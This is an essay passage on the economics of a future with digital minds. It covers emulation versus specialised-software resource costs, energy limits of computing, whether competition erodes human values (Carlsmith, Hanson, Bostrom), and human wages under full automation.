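A power strong enough to prevent all this could also do great harm. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who fears that a world government could turn totalitarian and last much longer than earlier tyrannies. Its leaders would have no freer country to compare themselves with. They could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might even make them more secure, since avoiding all change would be the simplest way to keep power.

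Bostrom answers part of this worry by arguing that a singleton could be quite modest. It could be a democracy and leave most of its inhabitants' lives alone, and it could permit experiments because it could still step in if one turned dangerous. He also accepts that trying to create a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime, and he treats what to promote now as a separate question from whether a singleton is ultimately necessary.

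His examples show that a good singleton is possible, but they don't show that the first one would be good. Because nobody can overthrow a singleton, it can protect eudaemonic minds forever, but nobody could correct it if its founders chose badly. A world government that removed a 21% chance of value erosion but carried a 10% chance of permanent tyranny would be worth having only if the tyranny were less than 2.1 times as bad as the erosion.

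Assadi doesn't recommend creating one. He warns that efforts to prevent value erosion can increase other risks. He measures their potential by how much the best reasonable effort would reduce the probability of erosion, so lowering it from 21% to 19% would be a gain of two percentage points. He suspects the gain would be small, because the people who most fear value erosion tend to think that deliberate decisions have little influence on history.

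Assadi suggests that multilateral coordination may be a more promising goal than world government. If several governments agreed on a few rules and otherwise stayed independent, people could still compare governments and perhaps leave a bad one for a better one. But each government could still gain by cheating, so the agreement would depend on reliable monitoring and enforcement, and he is unsure whether future technology will favour openness or deception.

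## How large the resource gap could be

Rules that keep humanlike minds in work would take more resources the larger the resource gap is. Suppose a law reserves 1% of all production for humanlike minds. If they need twice the resources of the cheapest digital workers for the same output, producing that 1% takes about 2% of the resources the economy uses. If they need 1,000 times as much, it takes 91%. A mind that lives on its wages can't survive in either case, but a government or a rich owner could easily support humanlike minds in the first case and would struggle to in the second.

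### Hardware and design

The energy a job takes is the number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, times the energy each one uses:

*energy* = *operations* × *energy per operation*

The number of operations depends on the worker's design, and the energy per operation depends on the hardware. An emulation and a payroll program can run on the same chip, in which case the ratio of their energy use depends only on their designs. A chip that used half the energy per operation would halve the energy use of both. A biological human differs from a digital worker in both design and hardware.

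A program can need fewer operations than a human brain but use more energy for each one. Suppose a job takes a program 10¹² operations and an emulation 10¹⁵. On the same chip, the emulation uses 1,000 times as much energy as the program. If a living brain does the emulation's work with a thirtieth of the chip's energy per operation, a biological human uses only about 33 times as much energy as the program.

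Chips suit some designs better than others. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a network with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. The simulation used 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen and reached about 1% of their combined peak speed. Neurons send each other tiny messages at irregular times, whereas a supercomputer's network works best with large, regular ones. A programmer starting from scratch can avoid that traffic, but an emulation has to reproduce it in some form.

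This handicap may be growing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak computing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth between chips by 1.4. Over a decade, those rates multiply computing speed by about 240, memory bandwidth by about ten, and bandwidth between chips by about five.

Brain-like hardware could help emulations catch up. Intel's Hala Point system has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and machines of this type do most of their computing only when a neuron fires. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take about 75 Hala Points, and matching the number of synapses would take nearly 800.

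### What a program can leave out

Moravec estimated that a human brain could fit in less than 10¹⁵ bits of storage. He allowed a thousand times more for a simulated body and surroundings, which brings the total to about 10¹⁸ bits. Dropping the simulated body and surroundings would therefore reduce storage by at most a factor of about 1,000.

Even that saving assumes that each person has a private simulated world. Moravec multiplied the 10¹⁸ bits by a million to get the storage for a city of a million people, without allowing for shared surroundings. If 1,000 people shared simulated surroundings, and their bodies took up little space, each person's part of the world would need about 10¹⁵ bits, so dropping it would only halve their storage.

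The savings can be much larger when a program does only one thing. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching a brain's overall performance would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used specialized chips equivalent to a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions a second. On these figures, it played at Kasparov's level with about a thirtieth of the computing power of a human brain.

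Arithmetic is a more extreme case. Moravec estimated that a person can follow a computer's instructions at a rate of less than one a second. A calculator that carries out one instruction a second can therefore match a person at arithmetic, even though the person's brain does the equivalent of 100 trillion instructions a second. The brain is also doing other things at the time, such as seeing and keeping the body upright, but these don't help with arithmetic.

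Few jobs consist entirely of tasks as easy to simplify as long division, so the size of the gap depends mostly on the parts of the job that are hardest to simplify. Suppose a program can do 90% of a lawyer's thinking with practically no computing but has no shortcut for the other 10%. It still needs a tenth of the computing that the lawyer's brain does, so the gap for the whole job is only a factor of ten. If the program has a shortcut for 99% of the thinking, the gap is a factor of 100.

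Present AI systems also use more resources when they are broader. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, describes a 2024 comparison in which general-purpose generative models used orders of magnitude more resources than specialised ones. An employer with a steady supply of one kind of task could save a great deal by using a specialised system, but an employer whose tasks keep changing might have to pay for a broader one.

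### How much of a brain to copy

Moravec estimated that matching what a brain achieves would take 100 trillion instructions a second. Copying how the brain works may take far more computing. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion.

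Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions a second for the human brain allows only 1,000 a second for each of the 100 billion neurons he assumed. He thought that was probably too few to simulate an actual neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate assumed very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of groups of about 1,000 neurons without simulating each one.

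An emulation has to follow the neurons individually, or in even more detail. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simplest common model of a spiking neuron, which adds up incoming signals and fires at a threshold, takes 4,000 to 40,000 operations a second. A model that also tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane can take over a million. These figures exceed Moravec's allowance by a factor of between four and more than 1,000, which is the design gap before counting any synapses.

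Synapses often take more computing to simulate than neurons do, and the total depends heavily on how often the software updates them. Updating each of 100 trillion synapses every tenth of a millisecond takes 10¹⁸ updates a second. If the neurons fire about once a second and the software updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, it needs 10¹⁴ updates a second, one ten-thousandth as many. Tracking the signals offsets some of this reduction, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect the computing for a whole brain to fall by a few powers of ten.

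Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation needs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would take 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail, and 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 10²⁸ bits of storage. Even the lowest storage estimate is at least five times Moravec's.

This range has not narrowed much since then. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider hardware requirements radically uncertain, because an emulation might need to include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells or particular proteins. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their work, identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

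Some of the lower estimates also describe a very limited mind. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed for two levels of detail, and neither includes the lasting changes in synapses that people need to form new memories. An emulated lawyer without these changes might remember law school but forget new clients after meeting them.

*CerebroSim* likewise shows that researchers can run a network the size of a human brain, which is much easier than emulating a particular person. The model's wiring comes from brain scans that show how regions connect but can't show individual synapses. To save memory, the software recalculates synapses when it needs them instead of storing them all. That works if a rule can generate the wiring, but someone's memories of a childhood holiday probably don't follow from any short rule.

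Part of the design gap may therefore come from ignorance. An engineer who doesn't know whether a protein matters has to simulate it in case it does. Engineers in a mature economy would presumably know which details an emulation could drop without changing the person, so their emulations would need fewer resources. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the brain's biology is irrelevant to the mind. The roadmap's range of 15 powers of ten reflects how little anyone knew about that in 2008.

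### Brains and chips

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. To compare it with a chip, we need to estimate how many operations per second its activity is equivalent to. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ for matching the brain's abilities in a brainlike way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, with a central value of 10¹⁶. These conversions are rough because brains don't do floating-point arithmetic.

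Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at more than 100 exaflops, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. The H200 has about the same peak speed and draws up to 700 watts, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026). It therefore uses at least 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation.

| Operations a second credited to the brain | Brain's energy per operation | H200's energy relative to the brain's |
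|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2 × 10⁻¹³ J | 3.5 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 35 times |
| 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 350 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 3,500 times |

The brain is currently the more efficient hardware on all these estimates. Counting the whole body, which uses about 100 watts, cuts the chip's disadvantage to a fifth of these figures. But chips seldom reach their peak speed and data centres need extra power for cooling, both of which increase the disadvantage.

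Today's computers are far worse than this at simulating neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a human-scale simulation from 2023 that used 14,012 graphics chips and ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain. If each chip drew 300 watts, an illustrative figure, simulating one second of brain activity took about 270 million joules, compared with 20 joules for a living brain. Running a mind on today's computers would therefore be vastly more expensive than running it in a brain, even with a crude model of its neurons.

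### The price of erasing a bit

Future hardware could be much more efficient, and physics gives some idea of the limits. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat. A bit of memory can hold a 0 or a 1. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, turns two possible states into one. The laws of physics don't let a closed system lose possibilities in this way, so the surroundings must gain at least as many, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum is

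*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, around 300 kelvins, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

The energy that an H200 uses for one operation could power about 240 million such erasures. An ordinary operation erases many bits, so suppose it erases 1,000. It would then need at least about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the chip uses about 240,000 times that. Brains also use much more than this minimum per operation, about 70 times as much if they do the equivalent of 10¹⁷ operations a second and 7,000 times as much if they do 10¹⁵.

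The limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling a computer lowers it, but this saves energy overall only if the computer has somewhere cold to send its heat, such as deep space. At 3 kelvins, the minimum is a hundredth of its value at room temperature. But if the heat has to go into a room at 300 kelvins, even a perfect refrigerator would use 99 joules to move each joule, which cancels the whole saving.

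Reversible computing avoids the limit in a different way, by not erasing information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, three pairs of inputs could have produced it, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, it can leave one bit alone and flip the other if the first is 1. Applying the gate again restores the original pair.

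A reversible computer can work out an answer, copy it to blank memory, and then run the calculation backwards to return its working memory to its starting state without erasing anything. In principle, this lets the energy per operation fall far below Landauer's limit. The method needs extra memory and about twice as many steps, and the machine must run slowly because its remaining losses, which resemble friction, grow with speed. A reversible economy might therefore have plenty of energy but be short of hardware, and the important gap would then be in memory and matter. An emulation that needed 1,000 times as much memory as a program would still use 1,000 times as much of the scarce resource.

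If ordinary, irreversible computers ran at the limit of energy efficiency and erased 1,000 bits per operation, an emulation at the bottom of the 2008 range would need about 0.003 watts. One at the top would need nearly 3 trillion watts, about a seventh of the world's present energy supply. The Sun's total output could power about 130 trillion emulations at the top of the range, or some 16,000 for every person now alive.

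But the highest estimates are of the resources needed to simulate brain chemistry on a digital computer, which may be a very wasteful way to reproduce a brain's behaviour. A humanlike mind doesn't need that much, since the human brain runs on 20 watts. If an emulation needed more than about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, it would use more energy than a brain even on this ideal hardware. Engineers might then do better to build devices that physically work like neurons, or to keep using biological brains.

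For work that uses the full range of human abilities, the number of operations a digital worker needs to match a person caps the gap. If it needed 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at the energy limit for irreversible computing, it would use 0.003 watts, and the 20-watt brain would use about 7,000 times as much. If it needed 10¹⁷, the gap would be about 70 times. A better design that needs fewer operations, or reversible hardware that uses less energy, could raise the cap. Neither figure applies to narrow tasks such as arithmetic, where the gap can be almost any size.

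### What a finished task costs now

Zeinali and colleagues compared the energy and cost of whole pieces of professional work done by people and by current AI systems. They ran five AI models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including accounting, website design and factory scheduling. For each task, an expert had already produced a document, spreadsheet or other file without AI and recorded the time it took. Another AI model then compared each AI result with the expert's, without knowing which was which.

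If the AI's work won or tied, the researchers valued it at the expert's hours times the median wage for that occupation. If it lost, they gave it no value but still counted the energy and money it had used. They measured the electricity that went to processors and memory, including during time spent waiting or using other software.

GLM 5.2, the model that produced the most value, took an average of 23 minutes per task, used 430,000 joules and cost $1.92. Its successful work was worth $74.19 per attempt, about 39 times the cost. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, produced 44% less value but used 77% less energy.

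Zeinali and colleagues don't count the energy their experts used, but we can make a rough comparison. GLM 5.2 saved 1.64 hours of expert time per attempt and used about 73 watt-hours for each hour it saved. Gemma used about 26. In an hour, a brain uses 20 watt-hours and a whole person uses 100, so the measured difference in energy is far less than a factor of 1,000.

Counting office energy on the human side changes the comparison completely. *MADP* (2026), which compares people and AI at processing 100,000 invoices a year, allows each worker ten square metres of office space at 160 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year. Over 220 working days of eight hours, that is about 900 watt-hours for each hour at work, or 12 times what GLM 5.2 used per hour saved. Biological workers do need heating and lighting, but an emulation wouldn't, so this energy use is no evidence of how large the design gap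 is.

Zeinali and colleagues also leave out important costs on the AI side: training the models, cooling the data centre and having an expert check the results. Checking could be the largest of these for now, because the customer doesn't know in advance which attempts have failed. If a reviewer earning $45 an hour spent half an hour on each attempt, the total cost would rise from $1.92 to $24.42, and the value would be only three times the cost.

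The energy used for training matters less once enough people use the model. At the H200's peak efficiency, the 2025 training run that Carlsmith compared with a brain would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules. That is as much energy as 5,500 people get from food in their first 20 years, if each averages 100 watts. It would be excessive for one digital worker, but it is spread across all the copies, as in Hanson's wage formula.

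The size of the gap also depends on which human workers the AI is compared with. Zeinali and colleagues repeated the comparison with experts who used AI. These experts took 23% less time on average, and GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often. The time it saved per joule fell by 65%, which raises its energy use to about 210 watt-hours per hour saved. The AI judge's verdicts are uncertain, since it agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 cases.

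The price of a task is a poor guide to how much energy it uses. GPT-OSS 120B cost almost the same per task as GLM 5.2 and took almost as long, but used 68% less energy. Smaller models also don't always make the finished task cheaper. Qwen3.6-27B produced less value than GLM 5.2, yet it cost more than twice as much per task and used 20% more energy, partly because it took 51 minutes. If computing gets cheaper but new models use more of it on every job, the price of finished work could stay the same.

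Figures for single requests are even less useful, because they leave out how many requests it takes to finish a job. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites 0.24 watt-hours for a typical request to Google's Gemini, 0.34 for one to ChatGPT, and 33.8 for a long GPT-5 prompt that needs a lot of reasoning. At 20 watts, a brain would use the first amount in 43 seconds and the last in an hour and 41 minutes.

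Estimates based on assumptions can also be very inaccurate. *Towards Sustainable Web Agents* (2025) estimated the emissions of two programs that carry out tasks on websites, such as finding monthly parking near Madison Square Garden. It estimated that one program's emissions were equivalent to driving a car 13 to 25 metres, and the other's to driving 39 kilometres. By the paper's conversion factors, the second program would use about 21 kilowatt-hours on a single task. That is about 180 times what GLM 5.2 used on a professional assignment, so the estimate for the second program is probably much too high.

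The measured costs show that software quite unlike a person can already do some skilled work for much less money. But these savings don't measure the resource gap, because an expert's wage also pays for her rent and holidays, and reflects what other employers would offer her.

In a mature economy, a digital worker need never use more energy than GLM 5.2 uses today on the same task, and a humanlike mind need never use more than a living person does. These upper limits don't determine the ratio between the two. If humanlike minds ran on 2 watts and equally capable digital workers on 1, humanlike minds would use twice as much power. If humanlike minds still needed 20 watts and digital workers needed only 0.003 watts, humanlike minds would use about 7,000 times as much. Today's measurements are consistent with both.

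## Whether holding human values slows growth

An owner who cares about people doesn't have to hire them. She can run the same software as a fitness-maximiser and avoid the extra resources a humanlike worker needs, whether that worker needs twice as much as a digital worker or 7,000 times as much. Her values slow her down only if acting on them uses resources she could have invested, or rules out something that would have made her richer or stronger. That loss is the competitive cost of a value, and it can be zero however large the resource gap between the two kinds of worker is.

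In his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith separates the two questions by distinguishing labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When a mother hires a security guard to protect her sleeping children, the guard does the labour, her values direct it, and the children are what she values. Carlsmith expects biological humans to be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work once technology reaches its limits.

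A person might instead have an AI assistant that earned money for her, defended her and brought back resources for her to spend on whatever she liked, however inefficient. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and thinks it may be wrong in many ways, but he uses it to ask whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if such an arrangement worked.

### How a small handicap adds up

Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One grows at a continuous rate *r*, and the other grows more slowly, at *r* − *δ*, because of its values. After *t* years, the slower group's share of the total is

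share = *e*^((*r*−*δ*)*t*) / (*e*^(*rt*) + *e*^((*r*−*δ*)*t*)) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δt*))

The common growth rate *r* cancels out, so only the difference *δ* and the time matter. If *δ* is a tenth of a percentage point a year, the slower group's share is 47.5% after a century, 27% after 1,000 years, and about one part in 22,000 after 10,000 years. Given unlimited time, any difference in growth rates would reduce that share to almost nothing.

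But exponential growth can't continue forever. Growing from present energy use to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings. If each doubling takes the slower group 1% longer, it has completed about 43.6 when the faster group finishes its 44th. The faster group then has 1.35 times as much, and the slower one has about 42% of the total. If each doubling takes 10% longer, the slower group has completed only 40. The faster group then has 2⁴, or 16, times as much, and the slower one has about 6% of the total. Even so, the slower group has grown about a trillionfold.

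These results are the same whether a doubling takes a week or a century. They assume that growth is exponential throughout and that there is no theft or war. The limit of 44 doublings protects the slower group only if its property remains secure after growth ends. Once all the Sun's energy is in use, rivals could still buy or seize each other's share, and that contest could go on for billions of years.

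Settlers beyond the solar system can't expand faster than light, so their growth is no longer exponential. Any handicap there from holding human values is better measured in distance than in growth rate, as in Shulman's race between the Eudaimonians and the Locusts.

### Where good values are at a disadvantage

An owner might also fall behind because it is hard to make AI systems pursue good goals at all. Carlsmith treats this as a separate problem and asks what would happen if it were solved and AIs could pursue any goal equally well. Any remaining disadvantage would have to come from the values themselves.

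His main example is the locust-like agent, a fitness-maximiser that consumes resources as an end in itself. Suppose burning a whole galaxy would let a coloniser reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people would hate to burn it, and so would an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, because it needs the galaxy as material. Those two could agree not to burn galaxies, but a locust-like agent has no reason to join the agreement because burning them is part of its goal.

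Carlsmith sees the same difficulty in an arms race. Two ordinary rivals would both rather spend less on weapons, so they can gain from a treaty. He then imagines locusts that love building weapons for their own sake. They would not want to spend less, so their neighbours would have to keep up or risk invasion.

He also lists disadvantages that don't require such an unusual opponent:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when their rivals are willing to.
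- The most competitive strategy may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which a good agent would count as a loss in itself.
- Good agents may have to protect frail biological humans, which gives an enemy something easy to attack.
- Rivals who don't mind what their successors value can save the expense of keeping those values fixed.
- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people to adopt.
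- Agents who don't stop to reflect may get ahead, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

Some of these could instead be advantages. Cheats may have trouble finding partners, and a reckless agent may destroy itself. Carlsmith takes little comfort from the recent success of liberal societies, because a century of history covers very few of the political systems that might exist.

Someone in the audience suggested that failures of strategy-stealing might hurt bad agents as often as good ones. Carlsmith conceded that his test is slightly unfair, because strategy-stealing has to work against every conceivable set of values and he can choose the worst possible opponent. Real competition might never produce that opponent, which he counts as a reason for hope. He also thinks there may be no single ranking of competitors, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

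This concession weakens the argument about full-blown locusts more than the argument about rules against lying or stealing. Agents willing to break such rules already exist, and they can profit from breaking them without valuing growth for its own sake.

### What restraint would involve

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from locust-like agents. People might ban the creation of such agents, or limit reproduction, space settlement, military power or technical progress. He finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

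He isn't sure restraint is possible either. Selection happens at many levels, including inside whatever organisation enforces the rules. An agent that starts to value money or power for its own sake may gain a small advantage, so the pressure towards locust-like values would continue even if nobody tried to create a locust. When a questioner pointed out that the first ones would be only half-locusts, Carlsmith replied that the same measures would apply to them.

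Another questioner worried that a restrained civilisation might meet aliens who had never held back. Carlsmith agreed that the restrained civilisation would then lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race, but he guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are close enough to meet.

### How much locusts could destroy

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks he overrates the danger from locusts. The commenter sees about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and estimates that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value. The second figure follows from the first if locusts destroy nearly everything when attack has the advantage and almost nothing when defence does.

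The commenter uses "defensive advantage" to mean that whoever reaches some resources first can hold them easily. Space is vast, and an attack from far away is slow and takes a lot of resources, so defenders might need only a small fraction of what they hold to repel an attacker, unless the attacker used far more. The commenter still wants serious precautions if attackers turn out to have the advantage, and while nobody knows which side has it.

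Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes one physical reason to favour defence. Launchers at home can accelerate an invasion ship, but it can't count on anything at the other end to slow it down, so it has to carry its own braking fuel. At speeds well below that of light, the ratio of the ship's mass before braking to its mass afterwards is

*m*₀/*m*₁ = *e*^(*v*/*u*)

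where *v* is the speed it must lose and *u* is the speed of its exhaust. If it must lose four times its exhaust speed, it needs about 54 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives. If it must lose ten times its exhaust speed, it needs about 22,000.

This argument applies less to destruction than to conquest, because a missile that only has to hit its target doesn't need to brake. Moving targets have some protection from long-range lasers. A gunner in the Andromeda galaxy would see a target in the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and her beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. She could predict where a star would be, but not a habitat that kept changing course. The commenter concedes that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge, in which case their owners would have to choose between efficiency and safety.

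The 20% estimate also leaves out attacks that destroy resources without capturing them. The most extreme would trigger vacuum decay, in which space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads at almost the speed of light. The commenter gives about a 40% chance that some agent could cause something like this. If so, a group with a tiny share of resources could destroy everyone else's, and good agents couldn't protect themselves by copying its strategy. They would need to police every place where someone might try it.

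Even with a strong defence, locusts would keep whatever they reached first. Suppose they settle 30% of the reachable universe when defence has the advantage and destroy everything when it doesn't. With an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, the expected loss is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 100%, or 44%. The commenter's lower figure therefore seems to hold only if locusts start late or remain rare.

A strong defence would also make it more important to arrive early. Another comment on the talk warns that a race to launch probes could put people who want to reflect first at a disadvantage. If two groups launch from the same place at the same speed, the one that leaves ten years earlier will reach every galaxy ten years earlier, barring accidents. The later group might spend those ten years deciding what a good life is and then find every galaxy occupied. A group can avoid some of this loss by launching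 first and sending its probes instructions later on what to build, but only if it can trust the probes to obey.

### Whether selection favours wanting descendants

A third commenter on the talk suggests that people use the word "values" for two things. One is the strategies a creature uses to survive and spread, such as an animal's instincts. The other is a goal that may have nothing to do with survival, such as making paperclips. It is easy to imagine copying a rival's strategy without its values if values are goals, but if they are the strategies themselves, copying the strategy means copying the values too.

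Christiano's patient planners have values of the second kind. In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that enough further evolution would make such values rare. People now have a jumble of habits and desires, many of which helped their ancestors reproduce. He expects their distant descendants, biological or artificial, to know plainly that what they want is more descendants.

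Habits tend to work best in the conditions that produced them. A taste for sugar helps a forager but can harm someone with plenty of food. A creature that knew it wanted descendants could work out what to eat in either case. Hanson therefore expects a simple, explicit goal to work better than a collection of habits when conditions vary.

He doesn't think changing who makes the rules would prevent this. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those best at influencing the government. Under Bostrom's tax on outsourcing, selection might favour minds good at winning exemptions.

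Helping everyone can also be a losing strategy. In Hanson's example, someone builds a useful bridge. Suppose the builder gives up ten units and each of 100 people, including him, gains one. The group gains 90 units, but the builder loses nine while everyone else gains one. If he has fewer descendants as a result, and they inherit his public spirit, fewer people will build bridges in future.

This argument is strong against unplanned generosity and inherited habits that no longer help, but weaker against patient planners. Hanson's premise is that selection favours minds that behave roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and valued descendants, and a mind with a different final goal might behave that way too. For example, a mind might want to build a billion concert halls once the contest is over, and know that it will need many descendants to build them. Until construction starts, it behaves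 like a mind that wants descendants for their own sake, so selection does not favour one over the other.

The concert-hall planner does have to keep working out that it should have descendants first. If this made each doubling take a millionth longer, the planner would still hold 49.999% of resources after its rival had doubled 44 times. Mistakenly stopping one doubling too early would be much more serious, because the rival would then have twice as much and the planner would hold a third of the total.

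The planner's final goal is also more vulnerable to copying errors than that of a rival that wants descendants. If one of the planner's descendants wants car parks instead of concert halls, it can still compete just as well, so selection won't correct the error and the planner must depend on technical error correction. The rival gets some help from selection, which tends to remove the error when a descendant stops wanting descendants, because that descendant will have fewer of them.

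A reader of Overcoming Bias raises a different difficulty for Hanson. Suppose group A scores 10 out of 10 for valuing descendants and 2 for effectiveness, while group B scores 4 for valuing descendants and 8 for effectiveness. If the groups start out equal in size, the average concern for descendants is 7. If B's effectiveness lets it grow to 95% of the population, the average falls to 4.3. Selection can therefore reduce the desire for descendants for a long time if that desire happens to accompany a weakness that matters more for growth. This delays the outcome Hanson predicts but doesn't rule it out, because an equally effective group that cared more about descendants might later outcompete B.

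What counts as a descendant is less clear. A commenter on Hanson's later post, *More On Evolved Values*, argues that nobody would be satisfied with a million children if they were mindless frogs. Someone could care about reproduction and still count only minds that love music as descendants. This would preserve a human value, but it would be a competitive disadvantage, because a rival who also counted mindless copies could make more descendants with the same resources.

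Hanson thinks the only way out is for a strong government covering the whole civilisation to stop evolution, or slow it almost to a halt. He thinks this could last only until the civilisation met aliens, and that it might slowly decay in the meantime, so he doesn't consider it worthwhile. In a note added to the post, he allows that the competition could have many possible equilibria, and that in some of them the most successful way to reproduce might also promote other values. But it might be hard to keep conditions that way for long.

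In *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make the rest of the mind look good. Even a mind whose decisions aim at long-term influence may gain allies by declaring other values and treating them as sacred. Different coalitions would declare different values, so he now expects public values to stay somewhat closer to present human ones than he once thought.

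A declared love of music matters less if no money goes to musicians. But Hanson adds that minds find it harder to be hypocritical when others can monitor their decisions closely. If digital minds could inspect each other well, those that declared a love of music might have to pay for some concerts to keep their allies. This would slow their growth, but losing the alliance might hurt them more.

### Values that can wait

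A value puts its holder at little competitive disadvantage if the holder can postpone acting on it, as Christiano's patient planners do. The disadvantage is greater if the value requires spending throughout the competition or rules out effective ways of winning.

The table compares several owners with a rival who starts with the same resources and reinvests everything for 44 doublings. It assumes that growth is proportional to reinvestment and that nobody can take anyone else's property. The last row also assumes that all investment goes to running workers.

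| What the owner does | Her share at the end |
|---|---|
| Postpones all spending on her values | Just under 50% |
| Supports a fixed group of people, at a constant cost that starts at 10% of her income | 47% |
| Spends 1% of her income on art every year | 42% |
| Spends 10% of her income on art every year | 4.5% |
| Employs only humanlike workers, who need twice the resources | About one part in 4 million |

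The second and fourth owners start by spending a tenth of their income. The second keeps spending the same amount, which becomes a tiny fraction of her income as she grows richer. The fourth keeps spending a tenth and falls further behind with every doubling. Supporting a fixed number of comfortable lives can therefore be cheap, even though the people living them can't put off consuming. It costs much more if their number or standard of living has to rise with the economy.

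A fixed cost matters most when it takes up much of the owner's initial income. If supporting the same people took three quarters of that income, her final share would be 20%. People who were free to copy themselves would also be harder to support, because the cost would no longer be fixed.

The last owner pays for humanlike labour because she values such work for its own sake. If she only wanted to support humanlike lives, she could let digital workers do the work and use their output to pay for as many of those lives as she chose.

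The effect of rules about means on growth is harder to estimate because it depends on what opportunities come up. An owner who refuses to steal may lose nothing if courts and alarms make theft unprofitable. But if a rival who started with the same resources doubles his by stealing from a third party, and she refuses to do the same, she is left with a third of what the two of them hold. She can't put off being honest until the competition is over, because honesty is about how she competes.

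Parenting and friendship lie somewhere in between. An owner can postpone creating a society where people have time for their friends, but she can't postpone being a friend to someone who needs her today. How much she gives up by waiting also depends on the speed of growth. Forty-four doublings take 880 years if each takes 20 years, but less than four years if each takes a month. In the faster case, some of the people she wants to spend the money on could still be alive.

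## Who would own what digital workers produce

The owners compared so far all started with something to invest, but most people live mainly on their wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of US output has gone to workers for over a century. If digital workers took over that labour, the money would go to their owners.

### When a job pays less than it costs to live

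If anyone can get a machine to do a job for $5 a day, no employer will pay a human worker much more than that. A worker who needs $40 a day for food and housing would then be about $35 short. A neighbour who doesn't work but owns 20 of the machines would have $60 a day to live on, because each machine brings in $5 a day and uses $2 of electricity. The power station's owner would also do well from selling that electricity.

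In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) guesses that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace people in every kind of work. Barnett separates wages from living standards and doesn't predict mass starvation, because people could also live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

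Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are more optimistic. In *Life after work*, published on their own company's blog, they expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, because people also earn income from investments. That income helps only people who have investments or a claim on someone else's.

### What trade can guarantee

Having a comparative advantage in something doesn't guarantee a living wage, although a common reply to such forecasts is that people will always have one. It does make some trade worthwhile, as it did for the humanlike mind that turned from checking contracts to writing songs. Suppose a machine can produce 1,000 contracts or 1,000 songs a day, while a person can produce one contract or ten songs. The machine's owner gives up one contract for each song the machine produces, so the person can sell her ten songs for almost ten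 contracts.

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a similar case in which people trade with ants. A vastly stronger trader might still find a job worth giving to an ant, because the trader has other uses for its own time.

But this reasoning doesn't account for the price of food. If the land that feeds the songwriter for a day could instead power machines that produce 500 more contracts, her food will cost about 500 contracts, and her wage will buy 2% of it. If she owned the land, she could grow her own food instead of trading, or rent the land out and buy food with the proceeds.

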